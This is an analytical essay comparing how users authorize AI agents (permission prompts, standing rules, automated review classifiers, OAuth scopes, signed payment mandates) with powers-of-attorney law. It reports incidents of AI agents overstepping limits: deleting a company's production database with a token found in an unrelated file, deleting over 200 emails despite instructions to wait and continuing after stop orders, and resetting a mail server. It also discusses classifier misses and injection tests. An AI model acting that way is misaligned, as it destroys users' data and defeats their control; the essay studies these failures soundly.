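A November 2026 survey of 203 developers by Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, suggests that developers who are careful with code can still be careless with permissions. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an AI agent wrote, 61 percent still often approved at least one type of action without close review. The figure for other developers was 67 percent, and the difference was not statistically significant. Reviewing the finished code is a poor substitute for reviewing the actions, since a command that deletes data or exposes a password may leave no trace in the code.

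Knowing about the risks did not seem to make developers more careful either. Of the developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving AI agents, 70 percent often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43 percent of the others. The association remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used AI agents, since heavy users could have both heard about more incidents and approved more actions. The survey cannot show what caused the association, but it gives little reason to expect that another warning would make users read more carefully.

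### A token for managing web addresses

Zhong and colleagues examined 290 public reports of AI agents misusing files and found that automatic approval contributed to 80 and uninformative prompts to 31. In one case, a user turned off deletion protection so that an agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90 percent of the project. Public reports cannot show how often such harm occurs, because people rarely report sessions in which nothing went wrong.

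An April 2026 incident at PocketOS shows how a token can grant more than its owner intended. PocketOS is a small company that makes software for car rental firms to manage reservations and payments. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, its founder, Jer Crane, says an AI agent deleted the company's live database and the backups stored with it in a single request to Railway, the company's hosting provider. The agent was Cursor, a programming tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

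According to an unsigned post on bubbles.town, the AI agent was doing a routine task in staging, a test version of the system, when a login credential did not match. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume, searched for a token that would let it do so, and found one in an unrelated file. Someone had created that token to add and remove web domains, but Railway also let it delete production storage without asking for confirmation.

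The company had to use a three-month-old backup until Railway restored the data from off-site copies, according to Particle.news' *Claude-Powered Agent Wipes PocketOS Production Database and Backups*. Most of the details come from Crane, who had reason to blame his suppliers. By his account, someone made a decision about web domains, and the token's design turned it into a much broader grant, which let an AI agent delete the database without anyone at PocketOS having decided to allow it.

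Even when a user states a limit, there may be nothing to enforce it. In February 2026, Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, connected an AI agent called OpenClaw to her main email account after weeks of good results with a test inbox. TechBriefly (2026) reports that she told it to suggest emails to delete but "don't action until I tell you to". It deleted more than 200 emails. Krebs on Security (2026) describes screenshots of her ordering it to stop while the deletions continued. She had to run to her computer to end them. Her instruction was clear, but OpenClaw's access to the account allowed it to delete emails without her approval.

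## Alternatives to blanket permission for AI agents

A user who wants software to enforce limits on an AI agent, but doesn't want to answer a prompt for every action, has four main alternatives to blanket permission. She can write rules in advance, have a separate model review the agent's actions, let software predict her answers to prompts from her earlier ones, or give the agent only narrow authority that soon expires.

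| Design | What the user supplies | Who decides on each action | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing rules | A rule for each kind of action | The user, either in advance or when a rule says "ask" | Most rules may only postpone the decision |
| Automated review | The task, in ordinary words | A separate model | The user can't easily see or predict the model's reasons |
| Prediction | A record of earlier choices | A model that imitates the user | The model repeats the user's mistakes and is least accurate on some sensitive data |
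| Narrow, expiring authority | Limits, such as a budget and a deadline | The AI agent, within limits that another company checks | A bad choice within the limits still goes through |

### Standing rules written by users

A standing rule can settle a whole kind of action before the AI agent starts work. In the August 2026 experiment, Yan compared such rules with two other designs. All 113 participants supervised the same simulated day, in which an AI agent handled their email and arranged a trip. Eleven of its 18 actions were necessary for the tasks they had set. The other seven, which overreached, were calling the airport, buying $12 travel insurance, buying a $25 lounge pass, permanently deleting an old timesheet, reading bank transactions, reading private messages, and announcing the trip publicly.

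Thirty-four participants approved or refused every action separately. Another 44 used a form of automated review, in which a model let some actions run and referred the rest to the participant. The remaining 35 first wrote four rules, covering spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and accessing private information. For each kind of action, they chose whether the AI agent should go ahead automatically, ask first, or never do it.

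| | Separate approval | Automated review | User-written rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overreach blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Prompts per participant | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Average time, including writing any rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

After statistical adjustment, the rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than separate approval and 14.5 points less than automated review. Only the gap with separate approval remained reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. Yan had added participants to the rules group after random assignment ended, but both gaps were larger in the original randomized sample. The rules did not reliably save time.

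Participants mostly used the rules to postpone their decisions. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, "never" for 16, and automatic permission for only 10. The 35 participants faced 245 overreaching actions in total. Their rules blocked 31, let 15 run automatically, and required a prompt for the other 199. Participants approved 133 of these when prompted, bringing the number of overreaching actions that ran under this design to 148.

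This challenges the hope behind much express-authorization law that people will consider a power if they have to grant it specifically. Yan's participants wrote only four rules, in plain language and with no answer preselected, and used them within minutes. Those who chose "ask" then saw a description of each particular action, including any amount or recipient. Their consent was specific, but not necessarily well considered. Participants had also answered questions about similar actions before the simulated day began. They approved 24 of the 56 prompts about actions they had earlier said the AI agent should never take.

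The rules on private information show the problem most clearly. Every private-data action that day was overreach, so a "never" rule would have blocked all of these actions without interfering with the tasks. Ten participants chose "never", but 23 chose "ask" and later approved 32 of 46 requests to read their bank transactions or private messages. Choosing "ask" was reasonable because they could not have known what requests were coming, but their later decisions were a weakness.

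Participants may have wanted some of the actions they approved, even though those actions fell outside the assigned task. All 31 participants whose rules led to a prompt about calling the airport approved the call. But excluding that call, the rules group still approved 61 percent of the overreach prompts, compared with 32 percent in the group that had to decide on each action separately.

It is unclear why having written rules made people more willing to approve. The "never" rules had already removed requests that some participants would have refused, so the remaining decisions were more likely to be approvals. This can't explain the whole difference, because even when the actions decided by the rules are included, 60 percent of overreaching actions ran in the rules group, compared with 40 percent under separate approval. Participants may have assumed that any request reaching them had already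 passed some kind of check. They also had nothing real at stake, and people might be more careful with their own bank accounts.

Rules that do settle whether an action is allowed can work, but they are blunt. The 16 "never" rules stopped 31 overreaching actions, but also 11 that the task required. More detailed rules, such as allowing messages only to known recipients, could block fewer necessary actions, but users would have to write more of them. Participants felt similarly in control under all three designs, so they may not notice when their rules protect them poorly.

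Such rules also need software that can identify an action's category. Yan used fixed categories in the experiment and separately tested a model for sorting real tools. In a simulation of "never" rules, the model let through 14 percent of the tools that the rules should have blocked.

### How automated review works

The model in Yan's experiment flagged all seven overreaching actions, and participants then approved 46 percent of them. If the software had refused everything it flagged, it would have stopped all seven, but also three necessary actions, such as booking the ride to the airport. Claude Code's auto mode, an automated review, makes most of these approval decisions in place of the user.

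According to Anthropic's documentation, the software checks each action in a fixed order:

1. It applies the user's own rules, which can block an action, force a prompt or allow it. It ignores the broadest allow rules, such as one for all Python commands.
2. It lets the AI agent read files and edit the current project without review, with exceptions for certain protected files.
3. It sends nearly everything else to the reviewing model, called the classifier.

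The classifier receives the user's messages, the project's standing instructions, and the commands the AI agent has proposed or run. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the agent can't cause a bad decision by claiming, for instance, that the user had implicitly approved a deletion. The company also removes the contents of files and web pages, which might contain hostile instructions. The drawback is that if the agent proposes to cancel a job by its number, the classifier may be unable to determine whether the number came from a real search or a guess.

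The classifier's instructions resemble strict construction. A request to "clean up the repo" does not authorize a force-push, a command that can overwrite a project's shared history. Even if the user says "you can force-push", they must also name the branch. An approval normally covers one action, so the classifier will block the next force-push unless the user gave standing permission. Automated review is stricter in this respect than a permission prompt, which the user can approve with one click without anyone checking whether they understood the command.

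Anthropic divides the classifier's blocking rules into "soft" and "hard" rules. A user can override a soft rule, such as the one against force-pushing, with a sufficiently specific request, but no request overrides a hard rule. The built-in hard rule forbids sending code, passwords or other sensitive data to outsiders. A user who wants to do so anyway has to leave automated review or run the command personally. Users can add their own hard rules, but someone who replaces the built-in list instead of adding to it loses that ban, perhaps without realizing it.

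When the classifier blocks an action, the AI agent usually looks for a safer way to proceed. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the software goes back to prompting the user. Approving the next prompt restarts automated review. If no user is present to answer, the blocked action does not run. Users can also write an "ask" rule to keep a decision for themselves, such as whether to run any command that begins with `git push`.

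### Harm in flagged sessions

In Anthropic's study of 1,053 testers, automated review caught far more planted dangerous commands than people did. From May to June 2026, the company also looked for harm in real work by examining sessions that its safety systems had already flagged, using only accounts whose owners had agreed to let it use their data. A model graded each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had requested the action. The threshold for serious harm was damage comparable to deleting rows from a live database.

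Serious harmful actions that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3 percent of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those with automated review. Anthropic found a gap at every severity level it tested.

This comparison supports Anthropic's claim, and it is useful because it comes from real projects, where users had something to lose. But it doesn't settle the claim, because the percentages describe only flagged sessions, and Anthropic does not report what share of each kind of session its systems flagged. If they flagged automatic sessions more than about 2.6 times as often as manual ones, serious harm of this kind would have been more common overall in automatic sessions, despite the lower percentage. That is possible, since automated review lets the AI agent work for longer without stopping. Users also chose their own modes, and some may have kept manual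 approval for their riskiest work, which would make manual approval look worse than it is.

Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic commissioned to test resistance to hostile instructions, recorded no successful attacks on three Claude models using automated review. But attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09 percent of the time even in bypass mode. Because the models already resisted nearly all of these attacks on their own, the test could not show much additional benefit from the review.

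### Errors, opacity and control

The error rates Anthropic measured for an early version of its automated review show how hard it is to judge consent. A fast filter checked each action, and a slower model reconsidered whatever the filter flagged. The filter alone wrongly blocked 8.5 percent of harmless actions, and adding the slower model reduced this to 0.4 percent. But the combined system missed 17 percent of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond its instructions, up from 6.6 percent with the filter alone.

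In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated "approval-shaped evidence", such as permission for a similar earlier action, as the user's consent. The sample is small and the company has since changed the system, but courts have faced a similar question about whether agreement to one thing covers another. Anthropic concedes that automated review may be a step backward for someone who checks every command carefully, and it still recommends personal review of high-stakes changes to live systems.

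A limit the user states in conversation can also lapse. If she says "don't push", the classifier blocks pushes until she lifts the restriction. But the software does not store her words as a rule, and it may lose them when it shortens a long conversation. To guarantee the restriction, she has to write it into her settings.

Automated review is also opaque. When it blocks an action, the AI agent usually receives only the name of the rule, such as "Data Exfiltration". The user can look up the rule, but this won't explain why the classifier applied it. She has even less reason to investigate an action the classifier allowed, since it may scroll past among hundreds of others.

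Michael and Roesner object more broadly to designs that apply one security policy to every user of a product, because users have different needs. Anthropic's version partly answers this by letting users list the repositories, services and websites they trust and write exceptions in plain English. But the more exceptions users add, the more they return to writing standing rules. Users who keep the defaults let Anthropic decide which risks are acceptable.

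### Predicting a user's choices

Predicting a user's permission choices is meant to account for individual preferences that a general policy leaves out. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025), 203 US participants imagined training a personal assistant and decided whether it could share particular data with particular tools, such as a passport number with a travel booking service. They could answer "always", "never", or yes or no for that occasion only.

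The researchers gave a language model each participant's earlier answers, along with details such as age, education and attitude to privacy. They also gave it recommendations based on the choices of similar participants. The model then predicted whether the participant would allow or refuse each new request.

The model was right 85.1 percent of the time. Its most confident predictions were right 94.4 percent of the time, but they covered only 25.9 percent of requests, and the user would still have to decide on the rest. Without any earlier answers, the model was right 66.9 percent of the time. Answers about one to four tasks raised its accuracy by 10.8 percentage points.

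These results are less impressive when compared with approving every request, which would have been right 69 percent of the time because participants had allowed 5,244 of the 7,563 requests in the test. The model's advantage is in predicting refusals, all of which blanket approval would get wrong. But it still predicted permission for 15.2 percent of the requests that participants had refused, or roughly 350. Software that acted on those predictions would share data that users had said never to share.

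Wu and colleagues also limited the test to "always" and "never" answers. For data the assistant needed, these made up less than half of all answers, and in the rest participants wanted the assistant to ask again next time. Yan's participants similarly preferred to decide later. The 85.1 percent figure therefore measures how well software predicts settled preferences, and the software's accuracy on unsettled ones may be lower.

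The model's accuracy varied widely by type of data, from 100 percent for fitness goals to 71 percent for driver's license numbers and 59 percent for payment details. With payment details, it mostly erred by refusing requests the user would have allowed. Wrongly refusing a request is safer than wrongly allowing one, but it leaves users with little help on some of the most important decisions. The researchers suggest sending such cases back to the user.

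They also emphasize how consistent people were within a subject such as entertainment or finance. *PrivacySIM* (2026) uses the same survey data to test whether language models can imitate people's privacy choices. It emphasizes that people differed from one another and that the same person might share a location with one app but not another. Both descriptions fit the data, since many participants were consistent and some were not. For one participant whose answers varied greatly between subjects, the model was right only 49 percent of the time.

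More accurate predictions would not solve the problem, because people's choices are an imperfect guide to what they should allow. Every participant made at least one permission decision that did not match what the task needed, and participants overshared much more often than they withheld necessary data. When they wrongly believed that a piece of data was necessary, they shared it 78 percent of the time, so a model that learned from their choices would overshare too.

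Cui, Ding and Bi (2026) have since tried to make predictions more coherent. Their paper, *Structure-Aware Transformers for Hierarchical Authorization in Personal AI Agents*, treats permissions as a hierarchy. If their model predicts that a user would refuse all access to her email, for example, it cannot predict that she would allow access to one folder. It produced no such contradictions in tests with simulated data, AI-generated profiles and real users' decisions. But coherent predictions can still be wrong about what the user wants.

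A more cautious version would use the user's pattern of approvals only to suggest a rule. Yan proposes that if a user repeatedly approves messages to one person, the software could offer a rule for that recipient alone and ask the user to confirm it. Salerno and colleagues describe Hedwig, a system that uses developers' decisions and feedback to learn when a programming agent should ask for more input. Both approaches keep the user involved, but they depend on her reading the suggestion or question more carefully than she read the earlier prompts.

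### Narrow and expiring access

The first three designs control how an AI agent may use its access. Another approach is to give it less access. A token limited to managing web domains could not have deleted PocketOS's database, and one that lasted only an hour would probably have expired before the agent found it.

Many online services issue tokens under a standard called OAuth, which lets a service limit each token to named "scopes", such as reading email, and give it an expiry time. These limits hold even if the AI agent ignores its instructions, but a user can choose only from the scopes that the service offers. If the service offers only "read" and "write", a user who wants the agent to add a web domain may also have to let it delete one.

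Broad scopes also give the user little idea of what an agent could do. Yan asked three people to label what 120 software tools could do, such as delete, send or spend. A method based on read, write and administrator scopes reproduced all the labels for only 17 percent of the tools, while a language model that read the tools' descriptions did so for 72.5 percent. Yan deliberately included ambiguous and high-stakes tools, so the scopes might do better on ordinary ones.

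A sandbox, which confines a program to part of the computer, can narrow an AI agent's access in a similar way. Claude Code's sandbox blocks network access by default. If a command needs to contact a website, the AI agent names the site and the classifier reviews it. Approval opens that site for that command only, so the user does not have to withdraw access afterward. Anthropic says that sandboxes require maintenance, because each new capability must be configured, and that some tasks do not work in isolation.

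### Signed payment mandates

Narrow authority suits payments particularly well because a price limit is easy to state and a merchant or payment company can check it. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, uses digitally signed records called mandates. Google released the first version in 2025 and added support for purchases made while the user is absent in April 2026. A "closed" mandate authorizes one exact purchase. An "open" mandate sets limits for a purchase the AI agent has yet to choose. The project's overview, *Agent Payments Protocol (AP2)*, gives a budget and a list of permitted payment methods as examples of these limits.

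Suppose a user wants running shoes for no more than $120 and doesn't want to approve the final choice. Under the current specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the purchase would work as follows:

1. The AI agent drafts open mandates containing the limits, and includes a cryptographic key that ties them to this AI agent.
2. A trusted screen shows the limits to the user and obtains her authorization. The software behind this screen may not use a language model.
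3. The AI agent chooses a pair of shoes, and the merchant signs a record of the exact order.
4. The AI agent signs closed mandates for that order.
5. The merchant and the company that holds the user's payment details check the signatures and limits, using ordinary code whose results are predictable. If everything matches, the company issues a payment credential for the purchase.

The specification recommends that open mandates expire as soon as the task allows. The signed records and receipts provide evidence if the user disputes the payment.

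These checks would stop an AI agent from spending $900 on a watch, even if a malicious website had led it to try. But they would not stop it from paying $119 for poor-quality shoes if a merchant had manipulated the product information. *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) identifies this as a basic limit of the protocol, which protects a mandate after someone signs it but not the information that shaped it. A valid signature therefore does not prove that the purchase matches what the user wanted.

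The researchers listed 48 threats to AP2 and rated eight of them high in at least one of the five arrangements they studied. They demonstrated all eight and ways to reduce them. No complete public deployment was available, so they built their own test system, and the results show what could go wrong but not how often. *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols* (2026) compares AP2 to three other protocols, but it too relies on the specifications rather than records of real purchases.

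Industry groups are trying to agree on common rules. The FIDO Alliance, which develops authentication standards, is using AP2 and a related Mastercard framework as a starting point for its payment specifications. EMVCo, which sets technical standards for chip cards, has released a draft framework for card payments by AI agents. The framework would give companies involved in a card payment access to information about what the consumer had authorized, according to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026).

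That information would help a bank detect a purchase outside the user's limits, but it would not show whether she had thought about those limits. The AI agent may propose looser limits than the task needs because it drafts the mandates, much as George Ferrara's nephew obtained the form that his uncle signed. AP2 recommends a short expiry but sets no maximum. A user in a hurry who only wanted a pair of shoes could presumably give valid signatures authorizing purchases of up to $5,000 over the next year.

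## How far the comparison with powers of attorney holds

A user who signs a loose payment mandate and a widow who initials every line of a power-of-attorney form have both authorized more than they considered. The legal remedies for the widow's problem may suggest ways to protect the user, but many of them depend on an agent who has something to lose and a judge who can examine the transaction afterward. Some also exist because the principal may be unable to object. These conditions are often missing when the agent is software.

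### What legal scholars compare

Scholars have mostly compared AI agents to agents in general, such as employees, brokers and lawyers. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) finds that AI agents raise several old problems of agency law. Kolt's main example is a user who tells an AI agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website. The instruction leaves open which website to use, which customers to target and how to market to them. Agency law fills such gaps by requiring agents to infer reasonably what the principal wants and to act loyally. Kolt argues that the usual ways of enforcing those duties (incentives, monitoring and penalties) work poorly on software.

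Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, treat agency law as a list of harms and look for engineering methods to avoid them. They warn that treating software as if it were a human agent could help companies escape liability. When Air Canada did not want to honor a price its chatbot had promised a customer, for example, it argued that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", but a Canadian tribunal held the airline liable.

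Neither article is about powers of attorney. The next table matches the safeguards for gifts and trusts to software settings, and these matches are inferences from how the safeguards and settings work.

| Safeguard for principals | Nearest counterpart for users | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Initials beside each power | A permission prompt for each action | The prompt describes an actual action, but a user may see hundreds |
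| Strict construction | Automated review that sets aside broad allow rules | Software does this before the action, a court afterward |
| Authority required in two documents | The user's permission plus a token from the online service | The token may allow far more than its owner intended |
| Limits that no document can lift | Actions that automated review always refuses | The user can usually switch to another mode |
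| Witnesses who receive no gifts | None in ordinary use | Nobody else hears the user explain what she wants |
| Duties that survive an express grant | None that the AI agent itself owes | Nobody can sue the AI agent |

The fourth pair is less close than it looks, because nobody can waive the English limit on gifts, but a user can avoid the ban on sending passwords to outsiders by turning off Claude Code's automated review. That makes the ban closer to a strong default.

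The two safeguards in the third pair share a weakness. A second document protects a principal only if someone considered it separately, and a token's limits protect a user only if someone chose them, as the PocketOS incident showed.

### Checking authority before the act

A principal may sign years before her agent acts, while a permission prompt appears just before the action it covers. Much of the advantage of this later timing disappears when users approve nearly everything.

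In an example from Desai and Riedl, someone tells an assistant to get an urgent document to a distant office by nine the next morning. The assistant pays $150 for FedEx, although the postal service would have charged $75. With a human assistant, the legal question afterward is whether it was reasonable to think the instruction covered the expense. Desai and Riedl suggest that an AI agent could do better by explaining, before it pays, that it plans to use the expensive service because the user stressed urgency and set no price limit. The user could then set one.

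Correcting a plan probably takes more thought than clicking "yes". But Desai and Riedl did not test the idea, and they caution that an AI system's explanation may not reflect how it reached its decision. Users might also learn to skip the explanations if they appeared before every action.

Software is better suited to enforcing limits on totals. New York lets an agent make routine gifts of up to $5,000 a year, but a bank handling one check cannot see gifts made from accounts at other banks. *Provable Authority* (2026) proposes a system that checks authority at each transaction and reserves part of an overall limit before the transaction goes through, so two simultaneous purchases could not both spend the last $100 of a budget. The system would also cover people acting for an organization, so a similar check could in principle help enforce gift limits under powers of attorney.

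A judge who interprets a grant after the act has the advantage of knowing what happened. The judge in Joseph Ridenour's case could compare nine checks with many years of similar gifts. Software has to decide before the consequences are visible, often with little information about the user's past choices.

### Withdrawing permission

Judge Phillips favored a strict rule for durable powers partly because a principal who has lost capacity cannot stop her agent. Most users of AI agents can withdraw a permission they regret, so there is less reason for a strict rule to override their choices. There is more reason while a user is asleep or away, because she can't stop the agent then either.

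She may also be too slow. If an AI agent acts every two seconds and she needs three minutes to notice a mistake and stop the agent, it will take another 90 actions in that time. Kolt adds that stopping an AI agent may be expensive if a business depends on it, and that some AI agents might be able to resist shutdown.

*Delegation Rights* (2026) argues that withdrawing permission should cancel the AI agent's active credentials and stop any pending actions. The agent may still have access, however, if someone has authorized it more than once. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes a system called VERA, which lets people keep using a shared AI agent as long as one independent grant of authority remains valid. This makes sense when two managers rely on the same agent, but someone who wants to stop it completely has to find every grant.

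Other people may also have relied on the old permission. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) explains that a principal can be responsible for an agent's act that she never authorized if her words or conduct led a third party to reasonably believe the agent had authority. If courts apply this rule to AI agents, a shop that had filled a user's earlier orders might be able to hold her to an order the agent placed after she withdrew its permission.

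### Who pays for a mistake

A court can order the widow's son to repay what he took, but an AI agent has no money and is not a legal person, so the loss falls on the user, a company or whoever was harmed. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a government department that authorizes an AI agent to refund fees of up to 5,000 rupees. Under Indian agency law, a refund within that limit binds the department even if the AI agent paid it on a false premise, because the agent acted within its authority. The department could discipline a clerk for the same mistake, but not an AI agent.

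Companies' terms of service often put the risk on users:

- Loyal Agents surveyed four consumer AI products and found that the terms of all four implicitly did so. Claude's terms, for example, made users responsible for their inputs and actions.
- The bank Chase holds anyone who deploys an AI agent responsible for its errors, even if it "exceeds the authority you gave it", according to PromptArmor's *How Vendors Deflect Liability for AI Risk*.
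- ConductAtlas, which tracks changes to terms, reports that users of the cryptocurrency wallet MetaMask bear responsibility even for unauthorized transactions by AI agents that use their credentials.
- After Meta bought Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, the new terms made users solely responsible for what their AI agents did or failed to do, according to *Meta Updates Moltbook Terms to Make Users Liable for AI Agent Actions* (2026).

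Chase's rule is harsher than the ordinary law of agency. Under that law, a principal generally does not have to honor an unauthorized contract unless she led the other side to think it was authorized or accepted it later. Reworked, a trade publication, points out that companies developed their standard disclaimers when a person reviewed each AI output before acting on it. The disclaimers are harder to justify when the software acts by itself.

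Courts may not enforce all of these terms. MetaMask acknowledges in its terms that consumers in the United Kingdom and the European Union have statutory rights it cannot exclude. In the United States, the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, in *Agentic AI Part II*, expects some plaintiffs to argue that an AI agent was defective because it did not require human approval for high-stakes actions. Stanford Law School's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* (2025) suggests that a company providing an AI agent for transactions could be the customer's legal agent, and so liable under agency law. But even if the company exceeded its authority, a court might find that the customer ratified the transaction by approving it afterward.

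### Who gains from a quick approval

These liability rules give a company reason to ask for approval even if the user doesn't read the request. In *Building Responsible AI Agents*, the law firm Fenwick advises developers to show users a website's terms before an AI agent accepts them, or at least to log the terms and show them afterward. This is partly to protect the developer if the website objects to the agent's access. *Agents Aren't Agents*, a critical paper on AI agents and agency law, warns that companies can use approvals to present harm as the user's own decision.

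A quick "yes" can therefore help the company by keeping the product convenient and creating a record of consent. This gives companies a motive to design prompts for skimming, but it isn't evidence that any company does so. Anthropic has published figures that cast doubt on the value of its users' approvals. Still, because a company that writes its own prompts can benefit from the answers, it is more like George Ferrara's nephew, who obtained the form that benefited him, than like a legislature that writes a statutory form.

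If the Restatement's rule on consent to disloyal conduct applied to companies, a company would have to show both the logged click and what the prompt had told the user, including about any interest the company had in the transaction.

### The case against the comparison

*AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*, by Cheong, Hua and colleagues, makes the most thorough objection to the comparison. Agency law assumes that one principal directs one agent, but the companies that train, host and adapt an AI agent all shape what it does, and the user cannot see most of their instructions. Lee (2025), in *AI Agents' Shadow Principals*, calls developers "shadow principals" because of this continuing influence. A judge can read a power of attorney, but Technically Law's *AI agents and the legal meaning of agent* notes that an AI agent's authority comes from prompts and settings that several people may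 have changed.

Desai and Riedl show how hidden influence can harm a user without breaking any limit she set. In their example, she asks an AI agent for a record player under $450, and it buys one for $350, although another shop sells the same model for $300. The AI company may have a deal with the more expensive shop. A careful, specific grant would not have helped the user, because the purchase was within her budget. Cheong and colleagues cite a test of 23 language models in which most recommended sponsored products over cheaper equivalents.

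The causes of harm also differ. Section 201(a) and the rules on self-dealing are meant mainly for agents who might enrich themselves or their relatives. Kolt argues that AI agents often fail through incompetence instead. Cheong and colleagues describe one that reset an entire mail server to delete a single email, and others that disclosed 124 emails with sensitive information because a stranger said the request was urgent. A court would ask who benefited from a suspicious gift, but that question would not have identified the problem with the mail server reset.

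These are strong reasons not to treat an AI agent as a legal agent or assume that it is loyal because the law requires loyalty from people. They are weaker objections to the narrower comparison of how much an approval reveals about the decision behind it. Routine initials and routine approvals are both weak evidence of a decision, regardless of who trained the software or what caused the harm.

### What the law of powers of attorney can teach

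The narrower comparison helps designers decide which actions need special treatment. *Delegation Rights* recommends permission that is explicit, specific to a task and easy to withdraw. Its list of serious actions includes irreversible payments, changes to security settings, legally binding submissions and deletion of important data. Like section 201(a), the list is based on the damage an act can do, so routine work can continue without constant approval.

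Experience with powers of attorney suggests two ways that permission requirements for AI agents could go wrong. A software company could list every serious action on one screen with an "allow all" button, much as some templates recite every dangerous power, and so meet a requirement for explicit permission without getting a considered decision. New York's gifts rider illustrates the opposite mistake, a long procedure that can defeat grants people want to make. No scholar cited here draws these lessons, but they do not depend on treating software as a person.

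### The duty with no counterpart

The safeguard with no working counterpart in software is the agent's duty of loyalty, which survives an express grant and which the agent has personal reasons to obey. After the widow has initialed every line, section 114(a) of the uniform Act still binds her son, and he could lose money, his reputation and perhaps his liberty if he ignores it. An AI agent has no further duty to a user who has granted it every permission.

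Developers can train AI agents to behave as if they owed such a duty, and Desai and Riedl recommend adding loyalty to the goals of that training. But training is a design choice that a company can change, and the company's interests may conflict with the user's. Under a specification OpenAI published in February 2025, its models were to give priority to the platform's instructions, then the developer's, then the user's. There are good reasons for this order, since an agent that obeyed only its user might help with crimes, but it means that users can't count on undivided loyalty.

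Giving an AI agent its own interests, so that penalties would deter it, could make matters worse. Kolt quotes the philosopher Matthew Oliver's objection that this would create "the very conflicts of interest that agency law tries to solve".

Placing the duty on a company is more promising. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* argues that the duty has to move because an AI agent cannot owe one, and Lee similarly favors adapting agency law over abandoning it. The duty would also have to hold regardless of the company's terms of service. *Agents Aren't Agents* notes that contracts can narrow an agent's duties, but some professions have obligations no contract can waive. In California, for instance, talent agencies need a license and may not split their fees with the employers who hire their clients. Most services that AI agents provide, such as managing email, have no comparable rule.
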